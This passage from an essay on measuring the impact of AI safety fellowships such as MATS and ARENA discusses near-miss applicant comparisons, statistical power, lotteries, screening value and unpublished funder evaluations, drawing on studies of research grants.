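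Regression discontinuity needs even more people because it has to estimate the slopes as well as the gap. If scores are spread evenly over the range it covers, it needs four times as many, or about 375 on each side of the cutoff for the larger difference and 1,550 for the smaller one.

The out-of-date figure for MATS matters here. If a third of its 120 fellows scored close enough to the cutoff, each cohort would supply 40 people. Three cohorts a year would give MATS enough people to detect a 20-point difference with a simple comparison, but detecting a 10-point difference would take more than three years. ARENA might have ten such people in a cohort, so it would need nine or ten cohorts to detect even a 20-point difference. LASR Labs has only 12 to 16 fellows in total.

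Thomas-Walters therefore suggests that programmes pool their data. To do so, they would have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety, which would be useful in itself. But a pooled study would mainly estimate an average effect across programmes such as MATS, ARENA and a policy fellowship. That average could hide one programme that works very well and another that does nothing.

A small study can still be informative if readers don't take a statistically insignificant result to mean that the programme had no effect. Suppose that 55% of 50 fellows and 45% of 50 near-miss applicants work in AI safety. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 30 percentage points. At MATS's marginal cost of $40,800 a place, each extra person in the field would cost $408,000 if the effect were 10 points and $136,000 if it were 30. This result is useful to a funder who would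 pay either price, but a funder whose limit is $200,000 needs more data.

### A model from Dutch research grants

Economists and sociologists have used near-miss applicants to study research grants for years. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) examined a Dutch programme for young scientists. Its funder interviews applicants, ranks them by average score and sets a strict cutoff between winners and losers. Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* describes a comparison of six winners just above the cutoff with six applicants just below it. This was presumably done for each funding round, since 12 people in total would be too few to prove much.

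Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as unsuccessful applicants with almost the same scores. By the start of 2018, winners from the earlier rounds were 50% more likely to be professors. A similar study of MATS would track the jobs, publications and grants of applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff for several years.

The review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the Dutch grant winners pulled ahead partly because rejected applicants stopped competing. Some of the gap was therefore harm from rejection rather than a benefit of the grant. The same could happen in AI safety, where a few people are known to have given up after a programme turned them down.

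For example, suppose half of 200 applicants would enter the field without a fellowship. The fellowship admits 100 of them, and 60 enter. It rejects the other 100, and 40 enter. A near-miss study would find a 20-point effect, but 100 people entered the field in total, the same number as would have without the fellowship. To detect this, a study would also need to ask rejected applicants whether they had applied anywhere else and why they stopped.

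Rejection doesn't always do harm. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) used the fuzzy method to study young scientists who had applied for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Near-miss applicants received less money from the institutes over the next five years, but a near miss made them 6.1% more likely to publish a highly cited paper within ten years, and their papers received 34% more citations on average. Both results only just reach statistical significance, so they may not hold up. Still, a grant can bring its winners more money without making their research better, and a fellowship could help people get jobs without making them better researchers.

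Some near-miss applicants will find a similar opportunity elsewhere, and evaluators have to decide whether to include them. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) compared 408 researchers who won British medical grants with 406 finalists who did not. They excluded another 45 unsuccessful finalists who had won an award from a different funder. This makes the comparison cleaner in one way, but it removes some of the strongest people from the unsuccessful group, which should make the grants look more effective than they are.

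Stavropoulou and Viney weighted applicants so that winners and losers matched on age, past publications, earlier funding and similar characteristics, rather than comparing people at a cutoff. This allowed them to use everyone who reached the final stage, but it can't correct for qualities that the reviewers noticed and the data don't record. Winners later brought in more research income, but overall they did not publish more or receive more citations. Women who won did receive more citations than women who lost. The overall result on publications and citations is fairly convincing because both weaknesses of the method should have favoured the winners.

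A study of AI safety fellowships should keep near-miss applicants in the comparison group even if they join another programme. If MATS rejects someone and she does just as well after a fellowship at Pivotal, her case is evidence that MATS wasn't essential to her career, but not that fellowships are useless. Only a study across several programmes could test that.

### Getting people into the field sooner

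Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the audit measured the wrong thing. He says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and doesn't expect all of them to owe their careers to it. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants. If they had a better option, such as a full-time job at METR, he thinks they would take it.

That last argument shows only that most fellows had no such job when they applied. They might have found one six months later without the fellowship. But starting six months earlier could be valuable, and how valuable depends on how much time the field has.

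In the invented fellowship above, 60 of the 80 people with posts would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship brought each of them in six months early, it added 30 years of work, or 15 if half of the posts would otherwise have gone to equally good people. The ten extra workers would do 30 years of work in the next three years and 200 in the next twenty. The 15 years gained through speed therefore increase the fellowship's effect by half if only the next three years count, and by less than a tenth if the next twenty do. Kidd expects AGI within a few years, so it makes sense for him to care about speed.

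A near-miss study that records when people start work can also show whether a programme gets them into safety jobs sooner. If 60% of fellows and 40% of near-miss applicants have safety jobs after six months, but 65% of both groups have them after three years, the programme sped up entry into the field but did not increase the number of people who entered it.

### Screening for employers

A fellowship might save employers work even if it changed nobody's career, because they can treat a place on it as a sign of ability. Thomas-Walters accepted this point when a reader raised it, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without the fellowship.

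Fellowships probably save employers only a modest amount of time reading applications. Suppose an employer has 300 applicants and spends ten minutes on each, or 50 hours. If fellowships' references let it start from a list of 20, it saves about 47 hours. Across the 130 or so new technical posts a year implied by McAleese's figures, that comes to about 6,000 hours, worth $600,000 at $100 an hour. By comparison, one MATS cohort of 120 costs about $4.9 million at the marginal rate. Preventing bad hires could be worth much more than the reading time, because bad hires use up scarce supervision, but nobody has tried to estimate how much.

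Screening also makes a near-miss study harder to interpret. Suppose two applicants are equally good, MATS admits one by a single point, and an employer then hires her because she did MATS. The study would show a benefit, because the fellow has a job and the near-miss applicant doesn't, even though MATS only moved the job from one good candidate to another.

### The exceptional few

The ML4Good selector who said that a camp for 15 people is run mostly for the best three also objected that near-miss studies compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth. Such studies have no comparison group for the top three, because the programme admits everyone like them.

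Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. They may achieve a great deal, but little of it because of the programme, which may make more difference to someone who was only just admitted.

She is probably right about the chances, but the programme's contribution also depends on the value of each participant's work. An exceptional researcher might do work worth that of 20 ordinary ones and have had a 95% chance of entering the field anyway. The programme's expected contribution through her is 5% of 20, or one ordinary researcher. For an ordinary participant whose chance of entering rises by 20 percentage points, it is a fifth of one. The programme therefore contributes five times as much through the exceptional researcher, even though she was a quarter as likely to have needed it. If her work were worth that of only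 two ordinary researchers, it would contribute half as much through her as through the ordinary participant.

MATS can use a near-miss study to decide whether to admit 130 people instead of 120, but not whether the programme should exist, as Thomas-Walters concedes. To assess its effect on its best alumni, a programme has to rely on detailed case histories, such as that of Apollo Research. People who turned down an offer could also serve as a rough comparison for strong fellows, though many will have declined because they had a better option.

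Training may not be the main reason for a fellow's success, even in the best-documented cases. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* combined results on Russian medical researchers with similar studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark. Grant winners seemed to do slightly better than unsuccessful applicants, but the author concluded that this was because people who already published a lot were still improving. Programmes that look for fast learners are especially likely to mistake such growth for an effect of the programme.

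### Lotteries and studies of past cohorts

Kidd's objections to a lottery were about mentors' choices and slow results. Thomas-Walters pointed out to him that these objections don't apply to a study of past applicants.

A small lottery among borderline applicants would give stronger evidence, but it would be slow. If MATS drew lots for 20 places among 40 borderline applicants in each cohort, it would need five cohorts to reach about 94 people per group. At three cohorts a year, plus 18 months of follow-up, this would take about three years. Someone who shares Kidd's view of AI timelines could reasonably decide that this is too long.

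People discussing the audit also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One person thought it would be harsh for the best applicant to lose a place by chance at a critical point in her career. Another replied that selectors can barely tell strong applicants apart, so an announced lottery would only make the existing luck visible. He suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had been good enough. Limiting the lottery to borderline applicants largely meets the first objection, since the clear favourites would still get in.

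Kidd also asked what anyone would do differently if they knew MATS's effect. Funders can't easily compare MATS with other ways of reducing AI risk, because few of those have been measured well either. But knowing the effect could change how MATS runs its program. If fellows found jobs faster than near-miss applicants but did no better research, MATS might put more effort into supervision and less into introductions.

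A programme studying its past cohorts could run the analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the results. To prevent this, it could publish its definitions and planned analysis before looking up anyone's career, then have someone outside the programme carry out the study.

### Evaluations only the funder has read

The audit found that the programmes with the most money often published the least. Kidd offered two explanations. He thinks AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that the well-funded programmes had less need of one. He also said that Coefficient Giving has done several very detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact, and he expects it has done the same for other large grantees.

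Both explanations are plausible. A funder that has given MATS millions of dollars has surely asked what it got for the money, and it can see confidential references that an outside auditor can't. Kidd at first suggested that the funder's evaluations might be better than independent ones, because so few people understand both AI safety strategy and impact measurement. He later agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, and said he would like AI safety to have its own version of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health.

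But an unpublished evaluation is of little use to anyone else. An applicant can't use it to choose between MATS and Astra, and a smaller donor can't tell whether it had a comparison group. Outsiders also can't check it for slips like the one in BlueDot's 2022 study, which readers could notice only because BlueDot published the study.

Coefficient Giving may also lack good data on some grantees. In a recent review of its grants to career programmes, it said that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards. Detailed investigations of MATS may therefore be little evidence of how well Coefficient Giving has evaluated the smaller programmes.

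Kidd's strongest argument for expert evaluators is that even accurate job counts can mislead. People in AI safety still disagree about whether training models on human preferences, one of the field's best-known techniques, has made the world safer or only helped companies sell more capable systems, and no comparison group can settle that. But a statistician with no view on the question could work out how many people a fellowship brought into the field and list their employers, so that readers can decide which jobs they would want to fund.
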